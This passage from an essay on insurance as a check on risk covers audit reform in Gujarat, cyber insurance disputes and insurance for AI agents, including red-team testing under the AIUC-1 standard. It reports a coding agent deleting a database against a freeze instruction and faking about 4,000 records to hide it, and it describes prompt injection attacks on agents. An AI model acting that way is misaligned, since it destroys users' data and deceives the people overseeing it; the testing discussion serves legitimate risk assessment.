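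The highest and lowest fees differed by 17,500 rupees, or about $350, per audit, which was trivial compared with the damage from a badly polluted river. Auditors had a reason to be accurate even though they did not bear that damage, because someone was likely to repeat their measurements within weeks. Ambac had billions of dollars at stake but could go for years without learning that its estimates were wrong.

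Quick checks only work on things that a second person can measure. A second team of testers can check a finding that an AI system refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. Neither accuracy bonuses nor insurance gives much protection for such risks, because nobody can check the assessor's estimate to award a bonus and an insurer rarely has to pay.

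Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the research. New software assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. The plants again pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they don't choose the auditor. Similarly, manufacturers paid for UL's tests while fire insurers controlled the laboratory.

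Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the experimental system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade over time, for example if the people who repeat the measurements begin to collude with the auditors. The system also relied on a regulator that punished serious violations, because the plants would have had no reason to change if the agency had ignored honest reports.

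### Insurance for company accounts

Listed companies normally choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, suggested in *A proposed corporate governance reform* (2006) that companies should buy insurance that compensates investors for losses caused by false accounts, and that the insurer should choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who wanted more work would then have to satisfy the insurer, which would pay for undetected fraud. PropertyCasualty360's *Can Insurance Solve The Auditing Dilemma?* (2002) describes this as making the auditor identify with the people who would lose from a bad audit.

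Each company would also publish its cover and premium, so investors could compare premiums for the same cover without seeing the insurer's files. Dontoh and Ronen predict in *Financial Statements Insurance* that companies would compete for low premiums by accepting better audits.

Nobody appears to have tried the scheme. Supporters have suggested letting companies adopt it voluntarily, with their investors' approval, but managers would have to give up control over the auditor, and those with something to hide would have the least reason to volunteer. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

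The bond insurers' failure suggests that the scheme would be weakest when losses are very large or arrive together. Enron's collapse cost its shareholders tens of billions of dollars, far more than an insurer would be likely to cover for one company. A recession can also expose false accounts at many companies at once. An insurer with a modest limit on each policy would still have good reason to catch ordinary misstatements, and its auditors could look for them by checking the accounts against invoices and bank records.

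## Cyber insurance and the quality of security data

Cyber insurers pay for losses when a company's computer systems fail or someone breaks into them. They have mostly relied on what applicants write about their own security. Critics of insurance as a check on AI developers cite this market more than any other. It covers a fast-changing software risk, and its supporters once expected it to make companies safer.

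The market grew out of a disclosure law. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. People who received these notices sued, and companies wanted cover for the legal costs. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security was so hopeful about cyber insurance that it gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the market. As Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, recount, officials and insurers expected claims data to reveal which safeguards worked. Insurers would then give discounts to clients that used them and update the terms every year, much faster than a regulator could. (Daniel Schwarcz is the law professor who criticised regulation by insurance with Kenneth Abraham, and Josephine Wolff studies cyber security policy at Tufts University.)

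### The yearly questionnaire

A company applying for cyber insurance answers dozens of questions about its security, such as whether it encrypts its data and installs software updates promptly. The insurer also asks whether it uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.

A truthful "yes" can still mislead the insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses MFA but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts, any one of which is enough for an attacker. The answer can also become false during the policy year if the company buys another business or adds a server.

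Insurers could send engineers to check, but most policies bring in too little money to pay for that. *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), estimates that four million or more American firms were insured in 2020. Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally* puts American premiums, including those paid to foreign insurers, at $9.14 billion in 2024. Divided among four million clients, that is less than $2,300 each, which would not buy many days of a security engineer's time. Large companies pay far more, but insurers worry about losing them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that many insurers keep using questionnaires because more accurate assessments would annoy clients, who could go to a less demanding rival.

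Most insurers therefore base the premium on a company's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security may pay the same as before.

### Travelers against International Control Services

In 2022 the insurer Travelers decided that International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, had given it a false answer about MFA. ICS had 150 employees, according to *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, an article by the law firm Taft. Its chief executive had to sign a separate form about MFA as part of the application (JD Supra, 2022). The policy began on 4 April, and in May criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

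After investigating the attack, Travelers alleged that ICS had claimed to use MFA for administrators' access to its systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers said ICS used MFA only for the firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, and not for the server or anything else.

On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy. It argued that the false answers were material because it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth. Seven weeks later the two companies jointly asked the court to rescind the policy. ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims, and each side paid its own legal costs (Insurance Journal, 2022).

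No judge ruled on the allegation, so the case doesn't establish whether ICS lied or misunderstood the question. Still, ICS had just suffered a ransomware attack, so it had a strong reason to defend its cover in court if it had a good defence.

Before Travelers sold the policy, ICS had also told it about a December 2020 attack in which hackers logged in with an administrator's username and password. MFA exists largely to stop that kind of attack. ICS said it had improved its security since then, and Travelers seems to have accepted ICS's signature as proof.

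Ben-Shahar and Logue's "ex post underwriting" worked here in that Travelers avoided paying for a risk it had not agreed to cover. But Travelers learned the truth only after the attack, and only about ICS. Other clients may have given the same answer with the same gap in their defences, and Travelers would not have found out until they filed claims. Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestation of Security Controls* suggested that the case might change how underwriters treat such answers.

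### Forensic reports that nobody writes

Travelers got an exact account of which safeguard was missing at ICS. Insurers rarely get one in writing. Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 people about what happens after a breach, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance business. (Schwarcz and Wolff were among the study's authors, so it isn't independent support for their argument about AI.)

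A client that discovers an attack calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm usually runs. The law firm recommends investigators from a list the insurer has approved. These investigators have agreed in advance to prices typically about 30% below the market rate. The lawyer often hires them on the client's behalf, because American courts may keep an investigator's findings confidential if the investigator was helping a lawyer give legal advice. Otherwise, people suing the client can demand to see the findings.

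Most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports, since not writing one was the safest way to keep it from a plaintiff. One said that investigators wrote a report about 75% of the time before a court ruling about a report on a breach at the bank Capital One, and at most 25% of the time afterward. An investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases. Another described a long argument over whether a report could say that "the server was vulnerable". Most lawyers also preferred to give recommendations orally or in slides, since a written list of what the client should have done would help anyone trying to prove negligence.

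Insurers mostly went along with this. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. A liability insurer pays less when a plaintiff has less evidence, so it has a financial reason not to ask for a report. Without reports, it learns less about what causes breaches, and a minority of the underwriters objected strongly to this. But the insurer gets the full benefit of winning a current lawsuit, while it may have to share the benefit of better knowledge with whichever rival insures the client next year.

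The ICS case gives clients their own reason to withhold findings, since they could lose their cover if a report reveals a false answer on the application.

How much harm this does is less clear. Most of the lawyers thought clients were just as likely to act on spoken advice, though a sizeable minority disagreed. Investigators said that security staff could use a written report to win a larger budget. Woods and colleagues did not measure whether clients with written reports suffered fewer later breaches, and they warned that people have a reason not to blame their own profession. Insurance is not the only cause, because uninsured companies also want to win their lawsuits, but it does spread the practice. Four law firms held 38% of the places for law firms on insurers' approved lists, and one of them worked with 80% of the insurers. The arrangement also brings quick, affordable help to small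 companies that had no plan for an attack.

Insurers could learn more without much legal risk by asking for written reports on minor incidents, since few such incidents lead to lawsuits. Woods and colleagues also suggest that the law could protect forensic reports from plaintiffs while requiring companies to write and share them. Weil's proposal to make insurers disclose their risk assessments would not be enough here, because insurers can't disclose evidence that nobody recorded.

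### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument about AI

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from this history that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make AI safer. They first point to missing data. American companies did not have to report most cyber attacks, apart from thefts of personal data, and they kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods as defences improved, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. AI companies have similar reasons to hide failures. If a criminal uses an AI system to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved.

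Schwarcz and Wolff expect that inspecting each client will fail to make up for poor loss data in AI insurance, as it did in cyber insurance. Few insurers employ people who can test an AI system, and in a fast-growing market an insurer that spends heavily on inspections may lose clients to one that doesn't. Even a skilled inspector has to know which safeguards matter, and there is little agreement about that for AI beyond general ideas such as audits and red-teaming. Woods and Böhme, in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, give similar reasons why cyber insurers did not reward prevention as early researchers had predicted. Too many insurers offered cover, and nobody knew which security spending reduced risk.

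Cyber insurers also risk losses from many clients at once, because a flaw in Windows or in Amazon's cloud service could harm a large share of them. A fault in a widely used AI model could do the same. Insurers have responded by limiting how much cover they sell and excluding some of the worst events, such as attacks by foreign states.

Schwarcz and Wolff infer that AI insurers will also set premiums by crude measures such as a company's size and industry. These may keep insurers solvent, but clients won't be able to lower their premiums by spending on safety. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to focus on reducing what clients owe, by providing lawyers or requiring symbolic safeguards. They want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests instead. Congress didn't pass a law requiring reports of cyber attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting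 in Washington.

Crude premiums give companies little incentive to improve their security through discounts, but insurers can also refuse cover. ICS had to claim it used MFA to get a policy at any price. Such a requirement can change what companies do even if it never affects the premium, although it is hardest on honest applicants when the insurer doesn't check.

The point about inspection is weaker for frontier AI than for cyber security, because a policy for one of the few frontier developers could be large enough to pay for serious testing. The other premises apply at least as strongly, since these developers have almost no record of large losses and a fault in one model can affect thousands of businesses.

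Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may do well with some AI risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may become frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models. They also admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties in choosing safeguards. Their case for regulation is therefore strongest on reporting, because a government can require reports from every company, while an insurer can ask only its clients. Neither of their articles compares breach rates at insured companies with those at similar uninsured ones, so the claim that cyber insurance did little for security rests on evidence of how insurers behaved.

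### What the loss ratios show

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk fairly well in total. He relies on loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums), which insurers generally aim to keep between 40% and 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

The fast-spreading attacks WannaCry and NotPetya caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion in 2017. Yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout adds that among the insurers covering the largest and most complex cyber risks, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5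 billion. Early reports suggested it did not raise premiums much either.

The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. By Trout's own standard, a ratio of 32.4% suggests that insurers were overcharging. It also can't include most of the losses from NotPetya. Even in 2025, after years of growth, insurers based in the United States collected only $7.5 billion in cyber premiums, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). At a loss ratio of 32.4%, their losses would be $2.4 billion, less than NotPetya alone cost. Most of the NotPetya losses must have fallen on insurers in other countries or on other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. So the stable ratio doesn't show that cyber insurers had priced in an attack on that scale.

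Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when employees worked from home on poorly protected connections and criminals exploited people's fear and their dependence on official announcements. He therefore sees the losses as the result of insurers' failure to foresee a pandemic. He thinks insurers price the dangers they recognise well, even with little data, but fail badly with those they never considered.

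According to Reinsurance News, the insurance rating agency AM Best also links the surge in ransomware to remote working. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the unexpected ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, and if the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't explain its start. They add that insurers responded by doubling and tripling many clients' premiums, which they take as a sign of how little insurers knew about ransomware. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, written from a security specialist's point of view, says that insurers generally have little idea what leads to serious incidents and have consistently mispriced cyber cover as a result.

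Even if the pandemic caused most of the extra claims, it did so through ordinary weaknesses such as badly protected remote logins. An insurer with accurate data on those logins could have identified its most exposed clients when offices closed.

Trout also says that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels, as one would expect after a temporary shock. The claim about premiums is doubtful. Business Insurance reports that American rates fell by an average of 5% in the last quarter of 2024, the first quarterly decrease after seven years of increases, and a cut of that size can't reverse a doubling. Higher prices could also explain the lower loss ratios without any improvement in security. If an insurer doubles every premium and its claims stay the same, a loss ratio of 80% falls to 40%. The recovery does show that insurers noticed they were losing money and corrected their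 total income within a few years, which Ambac and AIG had no chance to do.

The profits also depend on exclusions and low limits for catastrophic events, which Trout acknowledges helped to keep losses down. He cites a 2023 estimate by the cyber insurer Coalition that insured American cyber losses have a 1 in 250 chance each year of exceeding $30 billion, more than three times all American cyber premiums in 2024. At that rate, an insurer selling cyber policies for 25 years would have a 90% chance of never seeing such a year, so good loss ratios so far are almost no evidence that premiums are high enough to cover one.

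Trout and his critics largely agree about individual prices. He writes that the totals reveal little about whether an insurer has priced each client accurately. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he describes his answer to Schwarcz and Wolff as a case for "engagement and intervention", not blind optimism. He thinks insurers could do better with frontier AI if the government required cover and encouraged a specialised insurer. That market doesn't exist yet, so the cyber record can't confirm or refute his claim.

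### Required controls and outside scans

Losing money made insurers more demanding. Daniel Woods, who led the interview study and now works for Coalition, describes this change in a Team Cymru interview, *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation*. Cyber insurers paid out about 10% of their premiums in the late 1990s, and some reportedly paid out more than 130% during the ransomware surge. An insurer that pays out only 10% of its premiums has little reason to spend money finding out which clients are careless.

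After ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline, America's largest oil pipeline, in May 2021, more insurers began to require multi-factor authentication (MFA). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers some of the credit for making MFA standard, but dates their influence to the 2010s. Insurers were not the only cause, since the attack also gave companies reasons to protect their logins whether or not they wanted insurance.

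Some insurers now also scan clients' systems from the outside for anything exposed to the internet, such as a remote login page or a mail server with a known flaw. The insurer doesn't have to trust the applicant, and it can repeat the scan throughout the year and warn clients about new weaknesses. A scan costs little per client, so it suits a market with millions of small policies.

However, an outside scan can't detect most of what happens behind the firewall, such as whether backups work or whether an administrator inside the network needs a second proof of identity. It might well have missed the gap at ICS, where MFA protected the firewall but not the server behind it. For these safeguards, the insurer still has to rely on the client's word or an inspection.

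Insurers and brokers hold the claims records, so most figures that link a safeguard to fewer claims come from them. They also sell cover, and often security advice, so they benefit from showing that the safeguards they recommend work. A more basic problem is that many of their records of clients' safeguards come from questionnaires. Suppose 1,000 companies say they use MFA. Of these, 600 use it everywhere and have a 1% chance of a claim each year. The other 400 use it only in places, like ICS, and have a 3% chance, the same as companies without it. Together they will average 18 claims a year, a rate of 1.8%. MFA will seem to reduce claims by 40%, although full use reduces them by two-thirds.

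A simple comparison can also overstate the benefit of MFA, because companies that adopt it early may also train their staff and update their software. Written forensic reports would help to separate these effects by recording which safeguard failed in each attack. The lawyers' advice therefore deprives insurers of evidence about which safeguards work, as well as details of individual cases.

### Falling prices and rising claims

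The American market's loss ratio rose 4.3 percentage points to 53.0% in 2025, exceeding 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. That is still within Trout's target range, and AM Best considers cyber insurance profitable worldwide, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). Insurers raised prices immediately during the ransomware surge, but this time they have kept cutting them. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row.

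Analysts disagree about whether the market is growing. AM Best reports that premiums at insurers based in the United States rose from $7.1 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, but it attributes most of the rise to one insurer, Beazley, moving existing business into the country from abroad. Fitch, another rating agency, reports growth of nearly 11% and attributes it to a surge in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026).

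The insurer Chubb found that its average claim stayed stable for small companies but rose considerably for mid-sized ones and even more for large ones (Insurance Journal, 2026). Chubb attributes the rise to the cost of business interruption and of lawsuits over privacy and stolen data. AM Best also sees more third-party claims, which take longer to settle. An insurer that charges too little to cover these claims may not find out for years, and meanwhile falling premiums make it harder to ask clients for proof of their security.

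CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, concludes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify clients' security. Insurers did not systematically pool their incident data or agree on standards that an outsider could audit. Yet CSIS also writes that cyber underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Both can be true if insurers supplied the checklist that companies used but could not tell which companies had followed it. CSIS may slightly overstate its case when it says that insurers never acquired tools to see their clients' defences, since outside scans reveal some of them.

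The yearly questionnaire is also getting out of date faster. CSIS cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that the time attackers needed to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. In *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026), Fitch expects AI to keep exposing flaws faster than companies can fix them, at least in the near to medium term. When flaws are exploited within hours, a company that answers every question truthfully can become open to attack the same day. An insurer that scans daily might catch the flaw in time on a machine that faces the internet, but it would have to rely on the client for everything else.

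## Insurance for AI agents and the tests behind it

Companies that sell AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) can now buy insurance based partly on tests of the agent. Cyber insurers have mostly had to trust clients' answers about safeguards the insurers can't see, but testers can send an AI agent thousands of trick requests and count how often it does something it shouldn't.

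Agents have already caused the kinds of loss these policies cover. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a bereaved traveller that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a partial refund afterwards, and a small claims court made the airline pay. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database after being told to freeze all changes, then created about 4,000 fake records to hide the deletion.

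Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover losses caused by AI agents. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they have charged nothing for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses, which leaves room for policies that cover them explicitly. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells such policies.

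### The AIUC-1 certificate

According to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Its standard for agents, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements on privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. One requires the company selling the agent to have a third party check at least every three months for hallucinations, false statements that the agent presents as fact. AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

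A vendor that wants a certificate first agrees with AIUC on what the agent does and which tools it can use. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, says that AIUC then helps the vendor fix any gaps and runs the technical tests, after which Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, adds that auditors must look at the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

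The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least quarterly. UL inspected factories for a similar reason, but an AI vendor can change its product much faster than a manufacturer could, by switching to a new underlying model or giving the agent access to a payment system. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC has not published a procedure for vendors that fail a quarterly test. (Mindgard sells AI security testing.)

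The vendor also has a lot of control over what the certificate covers. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A customer could see the certificate and then connect the agent to a tool that nobody tested. The vendor chooses its auditor too, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

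### What thousands of tests can measure

AIUC bases its tests on documented failures. Testers try to make the agent invent answers, leak personal data or misuse its tools. They also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward confidential files.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company says the tests confirmed that the agents were robust, but it doesn't say how many they failed. Many of the tests are also variants of the same attack, as Mindgard explains, so the agents faced fewer than 5,835 distinct attacks.

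On average, ElevenLabs' agents faced about 417 tests per category. If an agent passed all 417, and the tests were a random sample of the attacks it would meet, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.7%. An agent that handles millions of calls could still fail often. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random, and once one of them finds a trick that works, others can copy it.

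An insurer also needs to know how often people will try these tricks and what each failure will cost, because the same test result can go with very different losses. Suppose an agent handles 10 million conversations a year and, in tests, gives in to 2% of attempts to get an undeserved refund. If one conversation in 10,000 involves an attempt, that 2% rate means 20 bad refunds from 1,000 attempts, which cost $10,000 if they average $500 each. If one conversation in 1,000 involves an attempt, the cost is $100,000. If a trick that always works spreads online and all of the original 1,000 attempts use it, the cost is $500,000.

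AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani nonetheless describes red-teaming as a source of "synthetic data" that insurers can put straight into their pricing models. He was speaking on *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC. Old claims are a poor alternative. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so last year's claims came from much weaker systems. They recommend combining test scores with records of how clients use their agents, which would help with the missing half of the calculation. An insurer would still have to estimate the cost of each failure and the chance that a court would hold the client liable.

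### From the ElevenLabs policy to a claim

On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. It said that businesses were using more than three million of its agents for work such as customer support and sales. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations, leaked data and unauthorised advice. Clients name the three to five risks that worry them most and buy cover for those. (The summary gets the date of the Price-Anderson Act wrong, so its details deserve some caution.)

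ElevenLabs did not disclose the insurer, the coverage limit or the price in its announcement. Without the limit, outsiders can't tell how much money the insurer would lose if the tests missed a serious fault. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers, says AIUC's policies can go up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less coverage.

The newsletter also gives an invented example of a test and a later claim. A start-up sells a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. In testing, a prompt injection makes the agent issue a full refund that the rules don't allow. The start-up then makes the agent check the rules before issuing a refund and ask a person to approve large amounts, and AIUC repeats the test until the agent passes. The audit report helps the insurer decide whether to offer cover and on what terms.

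A month after the agent goes into service, someone changes its refund tool, and the agent issues several thousand dollars in unauthorised refunds. The start-up files a claim for a tool failure. After its adjusters investigate, the insurer pays the loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit.

In practice, a loss of several thousand dollars might fall entirely within the deductible, and the insurer would then pay nothing. The timing in the example is more realistic, because a quarterly test can easily miss a fault that appears a month later and does its damage within days. The insurer could learn of such a fault sooner by monitoring the agent's logs, if the client allows it.

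### Whose capital pays

AIUC works much like a managing general agent, a firm that underwrites and sells policies on behalf of insurers, whose capital pays the claims. According to TBPN Digest, traditional insurers currently hold the risk of AIUC's policies. Why You Should Join likewise reports that the partner insurer issues the policy and collects the premium, on which AIUC receives a commission.

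The insurer's identity is less certain. Mindgard cites unnamed media reports that it is Beazley, which operates in Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors called syndicates back insurance policies. This is weak evidence that Lloyd's capital backs the ElevenLabs policy.

AIUC's founders have said that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, according to Zeltser. If the insurers hold all the risk, that is true only in a limited sense, because AIUC would not have to pay the claims. It could still lose future commission, its reputation or its agreement with an insurer. Kvist said he expected AIUC to lose money at first while it collected data, but this doesn't show that AIUC would pay part of any claims. He may have meant only that commissions wouldn't cover its costs.

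### Commission on volume and on profit

A firm paid a percentage of premiums earns more by selling more policies, including policies it ought to refuse. Suppose a managing general agent gets 20% of premiums and can use either a strict test or a lenient one. The strict test turns away half of the applicants, including most of the dangerous ones. Leaving out the insurer's own expenses, one year might look like this:

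| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $5 million | $10 million |
| Claims | $2.5 million | $9 million |
| Agent's commission | $1 million | $2 million |
| Insurer's result | +$1.5 million | −$1 million |

The lenient test doubles the insurance agent's income but turns the insurer's profit into a loss. The agent is in nearly the same position as a certifier that earns a fee from every client it passes.

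Insurers can reduce this conflict by paying part of the commission out of profit. If the agent in the example also got a third of the insurer's profit, it would earn $1.5 million with the strict test and still earn $2 million with the lenient one. The agent would need two-thirds of the profit to earn as much with the strict test, and an insurer that gave away that much would have little reason to risk its capital.

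The insurer can also end the agreement, which may matter more. If it did so after two years of losses, the lenient agent would have earned $4 million in total. The strict agent, with a third of the profit, would pass that total in its third year. This works well for mistaken refunds, which quickly turn into claims. But a lawsuit over harmful advice can take years, and by then the agent may have collected a profit commission that the insurer should not have paid.

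The newsletter Why You Should Join says that AIUC may receive a contingent commission if its policies meet targets for both loss ratio and volume. The loss-ratio target would give AIUC a reason to want accurate tests, but the volume target would encourage it to sell more policies. The newsletter doesn't say how large the commission would be.

Profit commission does even less about rare disasters. If there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in one popular AI model causes claims from most clients at once, an insurance agent that ignores this risk will still earn its bonus in 99 years out of 100. In the bad year, it loses that year's bonus and perhaps its business, while the insurer pays the claims. AI agents are exposed to this risk because three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses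 caused by failures at these suppliers. That would protect insurers, but a vendor's policy might then not cover a mistake that began in a supplier's model.

### One company with several jobs

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps vendors prepare for the tests. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate them.

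AIUC replies that insurance gives it an incentive to be strict that the rating agencies lacked. The strength of that incentive depends on the commission terms, and it applies only when the vendor buys a policy. A vendor can get the certificate without one, and then no insurer loses money on that vendor if the tests were too easy.

Kvist told Goldman that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. But the insurers behind IIHS and UL paid for mistakes and could influence the testing. AIUC's announced investors, by contrast, are mainly venture capital firms and technology executives. Its partner insurers have to protect themselves by checking its work or withdrawing their capital.

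AIUC faces some outside pressure to be strict. About 100 security leaders from large American companies meet every six weeks to help shape the standard, according to TBPN Digest. Many of their companies buy agents and would suffer if a certified agent leaked their data. They can ask for a harder test, but they would struggle to tell from a certificate whether AIUC had tested a particular agent thoroughly.

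### Armilla and Munich Re

Armilla, a Canadian firm founded in 2020, distinguishes two kinds of AI insurance. GARP, an association for risk managers, describes one as a performance guarantee, backed by a group of reinsurers, for companies that sell AI, and the other as liability cover for companies that use it.

Under a performance guarantee, the seller promises that its model will work to a certain level, such as reading 95% of invoices correctly. If the model reads only 90% correctly, the seller owes its customers compensation, and the insurer covers that cost. Nobody has to sue or prove negligence. The insurer needs to know how accurate the model was before the sale and how accurate it is now, which both sides can check by comparing a sample of invoices with the model's output.

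The liability policy pays when someone makes a claim against the client, or in some cases when a regulator investigates the client. Armilla lists defamation, leaked data, wrong decisions by an agent, failures to pass a case to a person, and damage to property. A test of the model is less useful to the insurer here, because the cost also depends on how the client uses the model and what a court decides.

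Armilla's coverage limits are $25 million per client and $5 million per model. Its insurers therefore have good reason to look for ordinary errors in a model, but little reason to find out whether the model's worst failure would cost $10 million or $100 million.

Armilla's position in the market is clearer than AIUC's. *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's, lists the company as a managing general agent and a coverholder, a firm that Lloyd's insurers have authorised to issue policies for them. Its backers include the insurers Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex. These backers pay the claims, so Armilla faces the same temptation to sell too many policies if they pay it mainly by volume.

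The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, according to the website Insure Your Agent. As an insurer, it can back its assessment of a model with its own capital, which removes the conflict over commission between an insurance agent and its insurer. Its staff could still face Parsons's underwriting hazard if their bonuses depended on sales.

Performance cover gives an insurer unusually quick feedback. An insurer that expects 95% accuracy and gets 90% finds out within months, much as a second team found the Gujarat auditors' mistakes by repeating their measurements. But average accuracy reveals little about rare failures. A model that reads 99% of invoices correctly might still send one payment in a million to a criminal, and a sample of a few thousand invoices would almost certainly miss it.

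### Do standards, audits and insurance reinforce one another?

Dattani argues that the three parts of AIUC's business (a standard, audits and insurance) depend on one another. Insurers need a clear standard to tell safe vendors from dangerous ones. Audits keep vendors from falsely claiming to meet that standard, and vendors accept audits because they want insurance, preferably at a low premium.

The first two steps are convincing. Testing whether an agent will issue a fraudulent refund is better than relying on its maker's word, the way Travelers relied on ICS's. The third step is weaker, because the saving on insurance may be too small to pay for the audit.

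Few vendors would pay for AIUC-1 just to get an insurance discount. At the prices Trout gives for errors-and-omissions cover, a $5 million policy costs $15,000 to $150,000 a year, so a 20% discount would save $3,000 to $30,000. AIUC-1 has no list price, but *Why You Should Join* puts the cost of SOC 2, a common security audit for software companies, at $20,000 to $60,000. Unlike AIUC-1, SOC 2 doesn't include thousands of attacks on an AI agent.

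Companies that make AI agents have a better reason to pay if the certificate brings in customers. Ada, which makes customer-service agents, used its AIUC-1 certificate to overcome a large social media company's objections to deploying its product. Some customers may also insist on insurance. In their earlier article on making AI secure, Trout and colleagues describe how Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect customers against copyright claims over its AI tools. Its competitors soon made similar promises, and smaller vendors bought insurance so they could do the same.

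A vendor that will lose a large contract without insurance has to take the insurer's demands seriously. Similarly, with multi-factor authentication, the threat of refusing cover probably mattered more than any discount. So insurance can reinforce the standard, but much of the pressure comes from customers. If customers accept the certificate without insurance, the insurer loses most of its bargaining power.

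Whether AIUC's scores predict losses is still unknown. ElevenLabs reported no claims or loss ratio in its announcement, and its cover had only just begun, so it couldn't have compared its test results with later incidents. Kvist's remark about collecting data at a loss suggests that AIUC did not yet have the claims it needed to check its prices.

Checking whether test scores predict claims would take many clients. Suppose AIUC ranked 200 insured agents by test score, and each agent in the better half had a 5% chance of a claim each year while each in the worse half had a 10% chance. AIUC would expect 5 claims from the better half and 10 from the worse, a difference that could easily arise by luck. With 1,000 agents it would expect 25 and 50, a difference much harder to attribute to luck. AIUC would also have to publish the results for agents it had refused or required to change, since those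 show whether the test was rejecting the right ones.

### A shared record of AI failures

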